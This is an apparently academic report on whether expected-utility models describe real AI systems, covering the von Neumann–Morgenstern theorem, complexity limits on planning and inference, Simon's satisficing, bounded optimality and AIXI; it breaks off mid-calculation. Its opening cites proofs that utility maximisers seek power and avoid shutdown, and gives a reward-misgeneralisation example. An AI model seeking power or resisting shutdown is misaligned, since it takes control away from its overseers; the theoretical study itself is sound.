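# Whether utility-maximiser models describe real AI systems

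## What it means to call an AI a utility maximiser

A utility maximiser is an agent that assigns each possible outcome a number, its utility, which is higher for outcomes the agent prefers. It always takes the action with the highest expected utility, the average of the possible outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Economists and philosophers developed the model as a theory of rational choice under uncertainty. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, later applied it to machines. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), these researchers have traditionally assumed that advanced systems will act as if they maximised expected utility. The assumption matters because theorists have proved, for wide ranges of utility functions, that maximisers seek power over their environment and avoid shutdown. These proofs apply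 to real machines only if those machines behave roughly like maximisers.

Critics say real AI systems are not utility maximisers. For most utility functions, finding the best action takes more computation than any machine can perform, and many deployed systems approximate this too roughly for the theory to analyse them fully. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* adds that even a perfect fit would tell us little, since every behaviour fits some utility function, including that of an "agent" that does nothing.

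The usual response is that a model can be useful without being exact. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) rejects the standard argument that advanced AI must maximise expected utility. But he grants that a machine might approximate this with a less computationally demanding process, in which case the theory would be a good if imperfect model of it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes a similar point about beliefs, arguing that approximate updating of probabilities is still better than leaving uncertainty out, even though exact updating is NP-hard (roughly, nobody knows an efficient general method).

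### Outcomes, lotteries and policies

An outcome is a way things may turn out, in as much detail as matters to the agent. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, the probabilities adding up to one. A sure thing counts as a lottery too, with all the probability on one outcome, and the prizes of a lottery may themselves be lotteries. A utility function $u$ is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. If lottery $L$ yields outcome $o_k$ with probability $p_k$, its expected utility is

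$$EU(L) = \sum_k p_k\, u(o_k).$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. If the walker takes it, they are certain to stay dry but have to carry it, which has utility 5. If they leave it at home, they either get wet (utility 0) or stay dry with their hands free (utility 10). Leaving it has an expected utility of $0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 10 = 4$, so a maximiser takes the umbrella.

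The better choice can change even if the walker ranks the three outcomes in the same order. With utilities of 4 for dry with umbrella, 2 for wet and 8 for dry with free hands, going without the umbrella has an expected utility of $0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 8 = 4.4$, against 4 for taking it, so the walker now does better to leave it behind. The utilities therefore have to reflect how far apart the outcomes are, as well as their order.

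The walker chooses once, but an AI system usually acts many times, and each action changes what it can do next. Theorists therefore compare policies rather than single actions. A policy specifies what an agent does in every situation it may meet. A policy $\pi$ and the environment together determine the probability $P(h \mid \pi)$ of each possible history $h$ of events, and the policy's expected utility is $\sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\,U(h)$. An expected utility maximiser follows a policy that makes this sum as large as possible.

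Reward is easy to confuse with utility. In reinforcement learning, a training method based on trial and error, a system receives a number (the reward) after its actions, and the training procedure adjusts the system to increase its future total reward. In a mathematical model of the task, the total reward over a history can serve as $U(h)$. But designers use the reward to train the system, while the utility function in this dispute is supposed to describe the trained system's choices, and the two need not match. If engineers reward a robot for reaching the exit, and the exit happens to be green in every training room, the trained robot may head for exits or for green things.

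### The axioms and the theorem

People and machines do not arrive with utilities attached. What an observer can hope to see is which of two options they choose. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to get from such preferences to numbers, provided that the preferences obey four axioms:

- *Completeness.* Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent. It never lacks a view.
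- *Transitivity.* If the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then it likes C at least as much as A.
- *Continuity.* If B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence.* If the agent likes B at least as much as A, it still does after someone mixes both with the same chance of some third thing C.

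Continuity rules out any outcome so terrible that the agent would refuse any chance of it, however small, in return for a modest gain. Many people think they see their own death this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) replies that these people would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, despite the small risk of being killed.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$ such that the agent likes one lottery at least as much as another exactly when the first has at least as high an expected utility.

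The encyclopedia illustrates the theorem's construction with a traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Amsterdam, the worst outcome, gets utility 0, and Cardiff, the best, gets utility 1. Continuity implies that a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam, with some chance of Cardiff, is exactly as good as a certain trip to Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok gets utility 3/4. Independence implies that the traveller is just as happy when this gamble replaces Bangkok as a prize in a larger lottery. An even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam then becomes a 3/8 chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise. Enough substitutions reduce every lottery to a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The chance of the best outcome equals the lottery's expected utility, and the traveller wants it to be as high as possible.

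The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If Amsterdam had been assigned 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok's utility would have been 4, and every choice would have stayed the same. The utility function is therefore unique only up to scale and zero point, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit record the same temperatures with different numbers. For the same reason, comparing two agents' utility functions doesn't show which of them cares more.

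The axioms do exclude something. The economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in the early 1950s in which many people break independence. In one version there are a hundred tickets. Option one pays $2,400 on every ticket. Option two pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. Many people take the sure $2,400. Then the 66 tickets that paid $2,400 under both options become worthless under both. What remains is 34 tickets at $2,400 against 33 at $2,500, and many of the same people now go for the larger prize. Only a part that the two options share has changed, so independence forbids the switch, and no utility function over those sums of money reproduces both choices. (A function over finer outcomes, such as "nothing, after turning down a sure $2,400", can reproduce them. That loophole returns when the report takes up the charge that the model is empty.)

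The theorem takes an agent's preferences over all lotteries as given and proves that a function exists that matches them. It doesn't describe how the agent makes choices, so the agent need not contain that function or multiply anything by a probability. Several philosophers, including Jean Hampton and Lyle Zynda, have argued that an agent doesn't necessarily have a utility function just because one can represent it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the same agent can also be described as failing to maximise expected utility and having degrees of belief that break the laws of probability.

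The theorem also doesn't account for how hard it is to choose. *Three key problems with Von-Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theory* (2022), an entry in an online notebook, illustrates this with Fredkin's paradox, the observation that choosing between two nearly equal options is much harder than choosing when one is clearly better. In the theorem, the two cases are alike because any difference in expected utility, however small, determines which option is preferred.

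### Three readings of the claim

Because the theorem leaves the mechanism open, "this system is a utility maximiser" can mean quite different things.

On the *literal reading*, a utility maximiser contains a utility function and uses it to compute the best action. On the *as-if reading*, it is any system whose behaviour can be described as maximising some utility function, whatever happens inside. Bales distinguishes the two and works with the as-if reading, arguing that a system's internals make no difference to predicting what it will do. That seems right as long as the as-if description holds in the situations one wants to predict.

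The *limiting reading* is that systems come closer to expected utility maximisation as they become more capable. A common argument for it is that an agent whose preferences break the axioms can lose things it values for no gain, so there is some pressure to repair those preferences. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) accepts that this pressure exists but says that its strength is unknown and that it may be too weak to matter in many cases.

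"Closer" also needs a measure. One candidate is the margin $\lambda$ in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), where a bounded system reliably rules out a decision only if some alternative beats it by more than $\lambda$ in expected utility. If $\lambda$ is zero, the system is an exact maximiser, up to ties. One could then state the limiting reading as the prediction that $\lambda$ shrinks as capability grows, though other measures of closeness are possible and may not agree with this one.

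*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) uses a thermostat and a chess engine to illustrate that agency comes in degrees. The thermostat pursues a temperature, while the chess engine pursues checkmate and plans many moves ahead.

A classical chess program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on to some depth. A formula scores the position at the end of each line, for example by counting pieces. The program then works backwards, assuming that each side picks what is best for it, and plays the move with the highest resulting score. This comes very near to the literal reading, because the program assigns numbers to outcomes and calculates which action has the highest one. However, its behaviour maximises the score at the edge of the search, not its chance of winning, which is the goal any observer would ascribe to it. It overlooks wins that lie one move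 beyond its search, so someone who knows only that its goal is to win will sometimes predict the wrong move. The limiting reading fits better, since more time generally brings the program's moves closer to perfect play.

The literal reading is false of a thermostat, which doesn't score or compare alternatives but simply closes a switch when a reading falls below the set point. The as-if reading holds under ordinary conditions, because the thermostat does exactly what an agent would do if it preferred 20 degrees to any other temperature and could only turn a heater on or off. But if a candle is placed under the sensor, the heater stays off while the room goes cold. It is then false that the thermostat maximises closeness to 20 degrees in the room, and the description has to be limited to the temperature at the sensor. The thermostat does not support the limiting reading either, because a more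 accurate one would keep the room's temperature steadier but still wouldn't move the candle.

Chess also has a case where the as-if reading holds exactly and the literal one fails. Programmers have worked out the best move in every position for endings with only a few pieces left, and stored the results in tables. A program that merely looks up moves in such a table plays these endings perfectly without calculating anything during play. So perfect play is not evidence of an inner calculation, and finding no utility function inside a machine does not refute the as-if reading.

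Levine links this kind of description to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of treating a system as having beliefs and goals to predict its behaviour. He thinks the stance is pointless for calculators and compilers but increasingly useful for AI agents.

All three readings are about what systems actually do. Expected utility theory is also used normatively, to say how an agent ought to choose, and *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* treats it as common knowledge that real people fall short of that standard. Likewise, even if a machine does not maximise utility, doing so might still be the rational thing for it to do.

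### Two things called complexity

Participants in this dispute often say that utility maximisation, or a utility function, is "too complex". They can mean either of two unrelated things.

Computational complexity is how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. The expected utility formula sums over possible states of the world, and the number of states grows quickly as the description becomes more detailed. An agent that describes the world by ten yes-or-no features has 1,024 states to consider, while one that uses a hundred has about $10^{30}$. Bales notes that explicit maximisation is intractable when the description is fine enough and tractable when it is coarse enough. An agent can therefore make the calculation tractable by ignoring detail, but its choices then can't take that detail into account.

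Description length, also called algorithmic or Kolmogorov complexity, is the size in bits of the shortest program that produces a thing. Chess has a small description length because its rules and aim fit on a page, but perfect play from the opening position requires so much computation that nobody has been able to work it out. A table of a million random replies to a million questions is very long to write down, but looking up a reply takes almost no computation.

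The amount of computation that maximising requires bears on whether a machine could be a maximiser at all, while the length of the utility function's description bears on whether calling it one is informative. Bales points out that any behaviour fits a utility function that assigns a positive number to each action the agent takes and zero to everything else. But in general nobody can write that function down without first writing down the behaviour, so it predicts nothing new. By contrast, "Keep the sensor near 20 degrees" is one line long and predicts what a thermostat will do when nobody is watching.

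Bales tries to keep the model from being empty by suggesting that advanced systems will plausibly have relatively simple utility functions, perhaps because such functions are computationally tractable or because successful agents tend to favour simplicity. "Simple" here can mean either short to state or easy to maximise, and a function can be one without the other. The aim of winning at chess, for example, is short to state but hopeless to maximise. A useful as-if description of a real machine needs a utility function short enough to allow predictions, and the machine must have enough computing power to produce the maximising behaviour or something near it.

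## Rational choice meets the limits of computation, 1955 to 1997

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem leaves open how an agent could work out which action its utility function favours. Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who helped to found AI research, thought a theory of choice had to cover this computation too. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he proposed replacing the all-calculating "economic man" with a chooser who has only as much information and computing power as real organisms have.

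### Simon's alternative to maximising

A maximiser has to know which outcomes might follow each action and attach a definite pay-off to every one, which leaves no room for consequences it did not foresee. It also has to be able to rank any two pay-offs and, to maximise expected utility, it needs a probability for each outcome. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such calculations when a choice is at all complicated. He granted that the unconscious might be better at them than the conscious mind, but he didn't think anyone should assume so.

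In Simon's alternative, the chooser sorts outcomes only into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, looks for an action whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory, and takes the first one it finds. An owner who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price for a house sells to the first buyer who offers that much. Simon borrowed the psychologists' term "aspiration level" for this threshold. It rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, so an owner whose threshold starts too high will eventually sell. Simon later called this way of choosing *satisficing*.

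Simon tried the method on two middle-game positions in chess. Eight moves by each player allow about $10^{24}$ legal continuations, but he estimated that a player who looks for a clearly won position, and then checks whether the opponent can prevent it, would have fewer than 100 lines to examine. Two positions are a small sample, and Simon called the estimate rough. The method also depends on a fair share of won positions being recognisable as won, as they are in chess.

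One objection is that a rational seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, even if both are satisfactory. Simon replied that offers often arrive one at a time, so the seller never gets to choose between the two and only has to decide when to stop waiting. In an appendix, he worked out the best stopping rule, which is to accept any offer at least as high as the price the seller can expect to get by refusing today and choosing optimally from then on.

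Suppose the owner must sell within three days and receives one offer a day, which is equally likely to be $12,000, $15,000 or $18,000. On the last day the owner must accept any offer, which will be $15,000 on average. On the second day the owner should therefore refuse $12,000 and accept $18,000, and can either accept or refuse $15,000. This raises the average sale price to $16,000, so on the first day the owner should refuse $15,000, even though it would be acceptable on the second.

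The arithmetic is short, but it requires the probabilities of all future offers, which most sellers don't know. Simon's seller sets a high price, watches what people offer, and adjusts the price without calculating probabilities.

Simon wrote that if a chooser could measure the cost of finding options in the same units as the pay-offs, there would be an optimal degree of persistence. We could then describe this seller as maximising a pay-off that includes the cost of searching. But choosers generally don't know these costs. They also lack weights for trading off, say, a job's salary against its climate and prestige, so their preferences may not even be complete.

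That answer counts against the literal reading, in which the chooser itself does the calculation. It is weaker against the as-if reading, because an observer who knew the costs might find that the seller's rule of thumb comes close to the optimum. Simon did not rule this out. He remarked that judging which of two procedures is more rational usually requires a broader standard that treats both as approximations.

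Many economists were content with the as-if reading. Milton Friedman had argued in 1953 that one should judge a theory by its predictions rather than by the realism of its assumptions. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon complained that Friedman and other leading economists had offered full autonomy to research on actual decision-making, as long as it didn't claim to be closely related to economics.

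### How the cost of planning grows

In 1955 Simon could point to large numbers, but he had no general theory of how fast the work of choosing grows. Complexity theorists developed one from the 1960s on. They count a problem as tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of yes-or-no problems with such an algorithm. NP contains the problems for which one can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and a problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as everything in NP. PSPACE is the class of problems that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and its hardest members are PSPACE-complete. Most specialists believe that NP-hard and PSPACE-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, but nobody has proved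 this.

The standard model of repeated choice is the Markov decision process. At each step the agent sees what state the world is in and picks an action. It then receives a reward, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action. The best policy for a fixed number of steps comes from working backwards, as with the house. If $V_t(s)$ is the most reward the agent can expect from step $t$ onwards, starting in state $s$, then

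$$V_t(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s') \Big],$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for action $a$. A computer fills in the last step first and then moves towards the present, looking at each combination of state, action and next state once per step.

That is polynomial in the number of states. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis noted in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that the same is true of two versions of the problem that have no final step. They also proved that all three versions are among the hardest problems in P, so using many processors would probably not make solving them dramatically faster.

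So exact maximisation is tractable here if someone can list the states, but usually nobody can. A world of 100 yes-or-no variables has $2^{100}$ states, and a computer that processed $10^{18}$ states per second would need about 40,000 years to fill in a single step. Doubling the computer's speed would let it handle only one more variable in the same time.

Designers avoid the list by describing the world compactly, with variables and rules for how actions change them. A compact description is a smaller input, but it doesn't make the answer easier to find. In *Complexity of finite-horizon Markov decision process problems* (2000), Mundhenk and colleagues report a proof that no polynomial-time algorithm can compute the optimal policy for some very compact descriptions. Unlike most hardness results, this one doesn't depend on an unproved assumption about complexity classes.

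Planning gets harder again when the agent can't see the state. A robot that sees a door may not know which of five similar doors it is, and its best move may depend on everything it has seen so far. A policy must then specify an action for every possible sequence of observations. With two actions and two possible observations, the agent has one decision to specify at the first step, two at the second (one for each observation), four at the third, and so on. Over $T$ steps this adds up to $2^T - 1$ decisions with two options each, so the number of policies is

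$$2^{\,2^T - 1}.$$

For two steps there are 8 policies. For five there are $2^{31}$, about two billion, which a computer could still go through one by one. For ten there are $2^{1023}$, about $10^{308}$.

A planning problem can be easy even when it has a huge number of policies. With 100 visible states and two actions, there are $2^{100}$ ways to assign actions to states, but the backward calculation finds the best one without listing them because the best action in a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there. When the agent can't see the state, it has to track how likely each state is given its observations, and the number of probability distributions it might reach can double with every step. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning under partial observation is PSPACE-complete, so most likely no efficient algorithm solves every case. If there is no final step, there may be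 no algorithm at all. According to *Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards*, Madani and colleagues showed in 1999 that it is undecidable whether a good enough policy exists. AIXI, a later model of an ideal agent, is also incomputable.

### How hard it is to get the probabilities

A maximiser also needs probabilities, and calculating them is itself a hard problem. The usual way to represent many uncertain variables is a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from each variable to those that depend directly on it. Each variable has a table of its probabilities given its parents, the variables that point to it. Multiplying the matching entries, one from each table, gives the probability that all the variables take a particular set of values. Inference means calculating the probability of some variables given observed values of others, such as the probability of a disease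 given certain symptoms.

Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains that this is because a network can encode the satisfiability problem, which asks whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables makes a logical formula true. Each variable in the formula becomes a fair coin toss, intermediate nodes represent the formula's parts, and a final node is true exactly when the whole formula is true. The probability that the final node is true is then the share of assignments that satisfy the formula, so anyone who can calculate it can tell whether the formula has a solution.

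One might hope that a rough answer would be easier. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that it isn't, for either of two kinds of approximation. If the true probability is $p$, a relative approximation $V$ satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1+\epsilon} \le V \le p(1+\epsilon),$$

and an absolute approximation satisfies $p - \epsilon \le V \le p + \epsilon$. The relative case is easy to see from the coin-toss network. If $p$ is zero, $V$ must be zero, and if $p$ is positive, so is $V$. Even a very loose relative approximation therefore reveals whether the formula has a solution.

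For absolute error, a guess of 1/2 is never off by more than 1/2, so only smaller errors are of interest. A method that always gets within 0.4 could be used to find a solution to the formula. Given as evidence that the formula is true, the method estimates the probability that the first coin came up heads. If the estimate is more than 0.5, the true value is above 0.1, so some solution has heads there. If the estimate is 0.5 or less, the true value is at most 0.9, so some solution has tails. The procedure fixes the coin accordingly and moves on to the next one. After as many questions as there are coins, it arrives at a solution if there is one, and anybody can check whether it works. Random sampling doesn't help either. Huggins notes that a fast randomised method that is right with high probability would contradict what most complexity theorists believe.

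These results are about inference in *arbitrary* networks. Suermondt and Cooper, in *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* (1991), point out that exact algorithms take less than exponential time on some classes of network. The difficulty depends mostly on how tangled the network's connections are, which is usually measured by treewidth. Treewidth is low when the connections nearly form a tree. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2010), explain that the time for exact inference grows exponentially with treewidth but only linearly with the size of the network. They also prove that, under a somewhat stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, no algorithm is efficient on arbitrary networks of high treewidth. Some particular classes of these networks may still have another structure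 that an algorithm could exploit.

In 1997 Dagum and Luby found a condition under which approximate inference is tractable too. Roughly, the condition is that changing the values of a variable's parents must not make any of its values enormously more or less likely. The coin-toss network breaks this condition because its final nodes are certain to be true for some values of their parents and certain to be false for others. Huggins concludes that near-certainty makes inference hard, and that genuinely random variables are comparatively easy to handle.

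### What the hardness results leave open

The theorems apply to the claim that a system behaves as if it maximises utility, as well as to the claim that it literally does, as long as the utility function is given in advance. Suppose a machine could quickly choose the optimal action in every partially observed problem, by whatever method. If it were offered either a sure reward of $k$ or entry into a problem, its choice would show whether any policy for that problem is worth more than $k$. The machine could therefore solve a PSPACE-complete problem in polynomial time. So if P ≠ PSPACE, as is widely believed, no machine can behave like a fast maximiser of a given utility function in every environment. The theorems don't rule out that a machine's behaviour maximises some other function, chosen afterwards to fit.

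They also concern the worst case. A problem is hard in this sense if every algorithm is slow on some inputs as the inputs grow. Those inputs may be rare or artificial, such as a planning problem built to encode a logic puzzle, which few people need to solve. *A randomized approximation algorithm for probabilistic inference on Bayesian belief networks* (1990) describes a sampling method that is efficient "in many circumstances", even on large and densely connected networks. Its running time can be estimated in advance from the structure and probabilities of the network, which is useful because no such method can be fast and accurate on every network.

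Good decisions may also be possible without accurate probabilities. The walker's utilities were 5 for taking the umbrella and, for leaving it, 0 in rain and 10 in dry weather, so the walker should take it whenever the chance of rain is above 0.5. An estimate of 0.9 leads to the same choice as the true value of 0.6. Where a small error would change the choice, the two options are usually close in expected utility, so the wrong choice does little harm. A program can also be very strong without being optimal. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, although nobody had worked out perfect play.

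Worst-case hardness therefore implies at most that no efficient machine maximises utility exactly in every environment. How far a particular machine falls short in the environments where it operates is an empirical question.

### Reasoning about the cost of reasoning

AI researchers responded to these limits by treating thinking itself as something an agent can do well or badly. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), trace the idea to the statistician I. J. Good. In 1971 Good distinguished ordinary maximisation, which he called type I rationality, from type II rationality, which takes into account the resources that deliberation uses. In the 1980s Eric Horvitz and others developed this idea, along with "flexible" algorithms that return an answer early and then improve it. Reasoning about one's own reasoning is called metareasoning.

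A chess program provides a simple case. Suppose it gives move A a 0.5 chance of winning and move B a 0.4 chance. It could study B further, and it expects to find that B is really worth either 0.6 or 0.2, with equal probability. In the first case it would switch to B, and in the second it would stay with A. Its expected chance of winning after the extra study is therefore

$$0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.55,$$

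an improvement of 0.05. If the time spent lowers its chances later in the game by 0.01, the study is worthwhile. If the clock is running down and the time costs 0.06, the program should play A at once.

But this calculation also took the program time. To decide whether it was worthwhile, the program would need another calculation, which would also take time, and so on. A programmer can stop the regress by imposing a quick rule for when to think. Good proposed such a rule for chess, and programmers have done well with simple limits on how far ahead a program looks. But an agent that follows such a rule is no longer maximising anything when it decides whether to think. Russell and Subramanian add that choosing the best sequence of computations is often harder than the original decision.

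### Bounded optimality

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian concluded that earlier theorists had been maximising over the wrong things. An agent designer can't directly choose actions or computations. What the designer chooses is a program, and the program then generates both. The two authors set their proposal beside three older notions of rationality:

| Notion | What the agent does | Difficulty |
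|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | At every instant, takes the action with the highest expected utility | Choosing takes time, so no machine manages it outside trivial environments |
| Calculative rationality | Eventually returns the action that was best when it started deliberating | A chess program of this kind may take $10^{50}$ times too long |
| Metalevel rationality | For each decision, finds the best combination of computations and action | Finding that combination takes time as well |
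| Bounded optimality | Runs the best program that its machine can run | Somebody has to find the program |

The difference is clearest in the definitions. Let $\mathbf{E}$ be a set of environments with a probability for each, and $U$ a utility function over histories of the world. An agent function $f$ specifies an action for every sequence of observations. If $V(f, \mathbf{E})$ is the expected utility of behaving according to $f$, a perfectly rational agent has the function

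$$f_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_f V(f, \mathbf{E}),$$

where "argmax" means whichever $f$ makes the value highest. No particular machine appears in this formula, and usually no machine can produce the behaviour, because the best action is out of date by the time a program has found it. A program that searches chess to the end would choose the right move and lose on time. Bounded optimality replaces the agent function with a program $l$ from the finite set $\mathcal{L}_M$ of programs that a machine $M$ can run:

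$$l_{\text{opt}} = \operatorname{argmax}_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E}).$$

Here $V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$ is the expected utility of what happens when $M$ runs $l$, including the effects of any delays. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory has room for $2^{2^{26}}$ different programs, a number with about twenty million digits. Only some of them play legal chess, but at least one must do best under tournament conditions. A bounded-optimal program therefore always exists, even though a perfectly rational machine usually doesn't.

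### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian worked out the details for a machine that reads postcodes on letters and sorts them into bins. The machine has to decide what to do with each letter before the next one arrives, and it can't predict when that will be. The designer has several recognition procedures to choose from, and slower ones are more accurate. A program is a list of procedures that the machine runs in order. When the next letter is about to arrive, the machine acts on the best answer it has so far. It can also reject a letter, which takes no time.

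Running several procedures in a row is worthwhile when the machine can't predict when the next letter will come. If it knew exactly when, the best program would be the single most accurate procedure that finishes in time. If instead every second of delay subtracted a fixed amount $c$ from the reward, the best program would be the single procedure with the highest value of $q - ct$, where $q$ is the procedure's expected reward before the subtraction and $t$ is its running time.

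Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next ten seconds. One procedure has an expected reward of 0.2 and takes 2 seconds, another has 0.5 and takes 5, and a third has 0.7 and takes 7. If the machine runs all three in order, it has the 0.2 answer from second 2 to second 7 and the 0.5 answer from then on, since the last procedure can't finish before the deadline. The value is

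$$0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.25.$$

The 5-second procedure alone is just as good. Its answer is worth 0.5 and is ready for half of the possible deadlines, which gives $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. The most accurate procedure alone is worth only $0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.21$. If the quick procedure were slightly better, worth 0.3, the sequence would be worth $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.30$, more than the 5-second procedure alone.

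The authors then simulated a sorter that could choose from 40 neural networks of different speeds, assuming that accuracy rises with running time along a fixed curve. The best sequence and the best single network both peaked at about six letters a minute. At that rate the sequence did about 7 per cent better on the same hardware, and its advantage grew as the letters arrived more irregularly. The size of the gain depends on the assumed accuracy curve, but the proof that the sequence is optimal for its class of programs doesn't depend on the simulation.

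While sorting, this machine runs a fixed list and uses the best answer available. It doesn't calculate the expected utility of sending a letter to one bin or another. The calculation took place beforehand, when the designer chose the list.

### The designer as maximiser

Russell and Subramanian write that the utility function is "external to the agent" and defines the designer's problem. An agent may contain a representation of it but needn't. Their theory therefore judges success by expected utility, but the literal reading can be false of a bounded-optimal machine. The as-if reading can also fail if the function in question is the designer's. For example, the mail sorter sometimes acts on its worst procedure because a letter came early, so an observer who assumed it perfectly maximised correct deliveries would mispredict its behaviour.

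A model that assumes perfect rationality can also get the kind of behaviour wrong, not just its precision. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. If perfectly rational players know how many rounds they will play, they defect in every round, because they have no reason to cooperate in the last round, so none in the one before, and so on back to the start. Russell and Subramanian cite Abraham Neyman's result that if the players are simple machines with limited memory, there is an equilibrium in which they mostly cooperate, as long as their number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

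The limiting reading is more defensible. If a larger machine can run every program that a smaller one can, at least as fast, and extra speed never hurts, then the best program on the larger machine achieves at least as much expected utility as the best program on the smaller one. As machines grow, the best program's performance therefore moves closer to the perfect agent's or stays the same distance from it. But this holds only if somebody finds the best program for each machine.

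Finding the best program can be very hard. For the mail sorter it isn't, because the programs are just sequences of ready-made procedures, and an algorithm like the backward calculation above finds the best sequence. In general, though, the designer faces a planning problem of the same kind that was too hard for the agent. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* examines a version in which the agent can't see the state and the policy has to be small, and shows that this restriction moves the problem from PSPACE-complete down to a lower class that still contains all of NP. But the designer has more time before deployment than the agent has between two letters, and one search serves every decision the program will ever make.

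Russell and Subramanian accepted that strict bounded optimality is probably too demanding for complicated agents and proposed a weaker standard, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. A program meets this standard if, on a machine faster by some constant factor $k$, it does at least as well as any other program does on the original machine, once the environments are complex enough. Under this standard, good programs can be built without knowing the deadline, by running in order a series of good programs designed for deadlines of 1 second, 2 seconds, 4, 8 and so on. To match a program designed for exactly the right deadline, the machine may have to run one designed for nearly twice the time. Running the earlier programs first at most doubles the total time, so a machine four times as fast is enough.

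They also showed how learning could take over part of the designer's work. If a learning algorithm finds procedures whose expected reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best of their kind, and estimates those rewards to within $\epsilon_q$, then with high probability the program the designer assembles from them falls short of the bounded-optimal one by at most $\epsilon + 2\epsilon_q$. The guarantee assumes that training episodes come from the same environments in which the machine will work, and that the algorithm does get close to the best procedure available. Without such a guarantee, calling a trained system bounded-optimal is a substantial claim, because it means that no other program that fits on the same machine would do better.

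## AIXI, the argument for AI drives and the first dispute over their relevance, 2000 to 2015

Russell and Subramanian looked for the best program that a given machine could run. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter instead worked out what an ideal agent would do with unlimited computation. He combined decision theory, which specifies the best action for an agent that knows the relevant probabilities, with Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. Solomonoff induction supplies the probabilities when the agent starts with no knowledge of its environment. Hutter called the resulting agent AIXI.

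AIXI's utility is the total reward it receives, so whoever sets the rewards sets its goal. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) thought this was general enough because most, if not all, known aspects of intelligence can be expressed as maximising some utility function.

### AIXI's equation

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, express AIXI's choice of action in one long formula, which is easier to follow in two parts. The first part gives a weight to each possible course of events:

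$$W(e_1 \dots e_n \mid a_1 \dots a_n) = \sum_{q \text{ fits}} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

AIXI models its environment as an unknown computer program $q$. After each of the agent's actions $a_1, a_2, \dots$, the program returns a percept $e_k$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_k$. A program fits the agent's experience if it would return exactly the percepts $e_1 \dots e_n$ in response to the actions $a_1 \dots a_n$. Its length in bits, $\ell(q)$, is measured on a universal computer $U$, which can run any program. AIXI keeps every program that fits but gives shorter ones more weight, so a program that is ten bits shorter counts about a thousand times as much.

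The second part picks the action at step $t$ by looking $m$ steps ahead, to step $n = t + m$:

$$a_t^* = \operatorname{argmax}_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \cdots \max_{a_n} \sum_{e_n} W(e_1 \dots e_n \mid a_1 \dots a_n) \sum_{k=t}^{n} r_k.$$

The actions and percepts before step $t$ are already in AIXI's history, and the last sum adds up the rewards in one possible future. The alternating sums and maxima are the backward calculation that solves a Markov decision process, applied to whole histories instead of states. Each alternating sum averages over what the environment might do, and each maximum represents a choice AIXI will make.

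Suppose a button has paid 1 unit on each of the five occasions when the agent pressed it, and only two programs fit this history. In a 20-bit program the button always pays 1. In a 23-bit program it pays five times and then costs the agent 10 at every further press. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so AIXI gives it a probability of 8/9. If there is time for only one more press, the expected reward is

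$$\tfrac{8}{9} \times 1 - \tfrac{1}{9} \times 10 = -\tfrac{2}{9},$$

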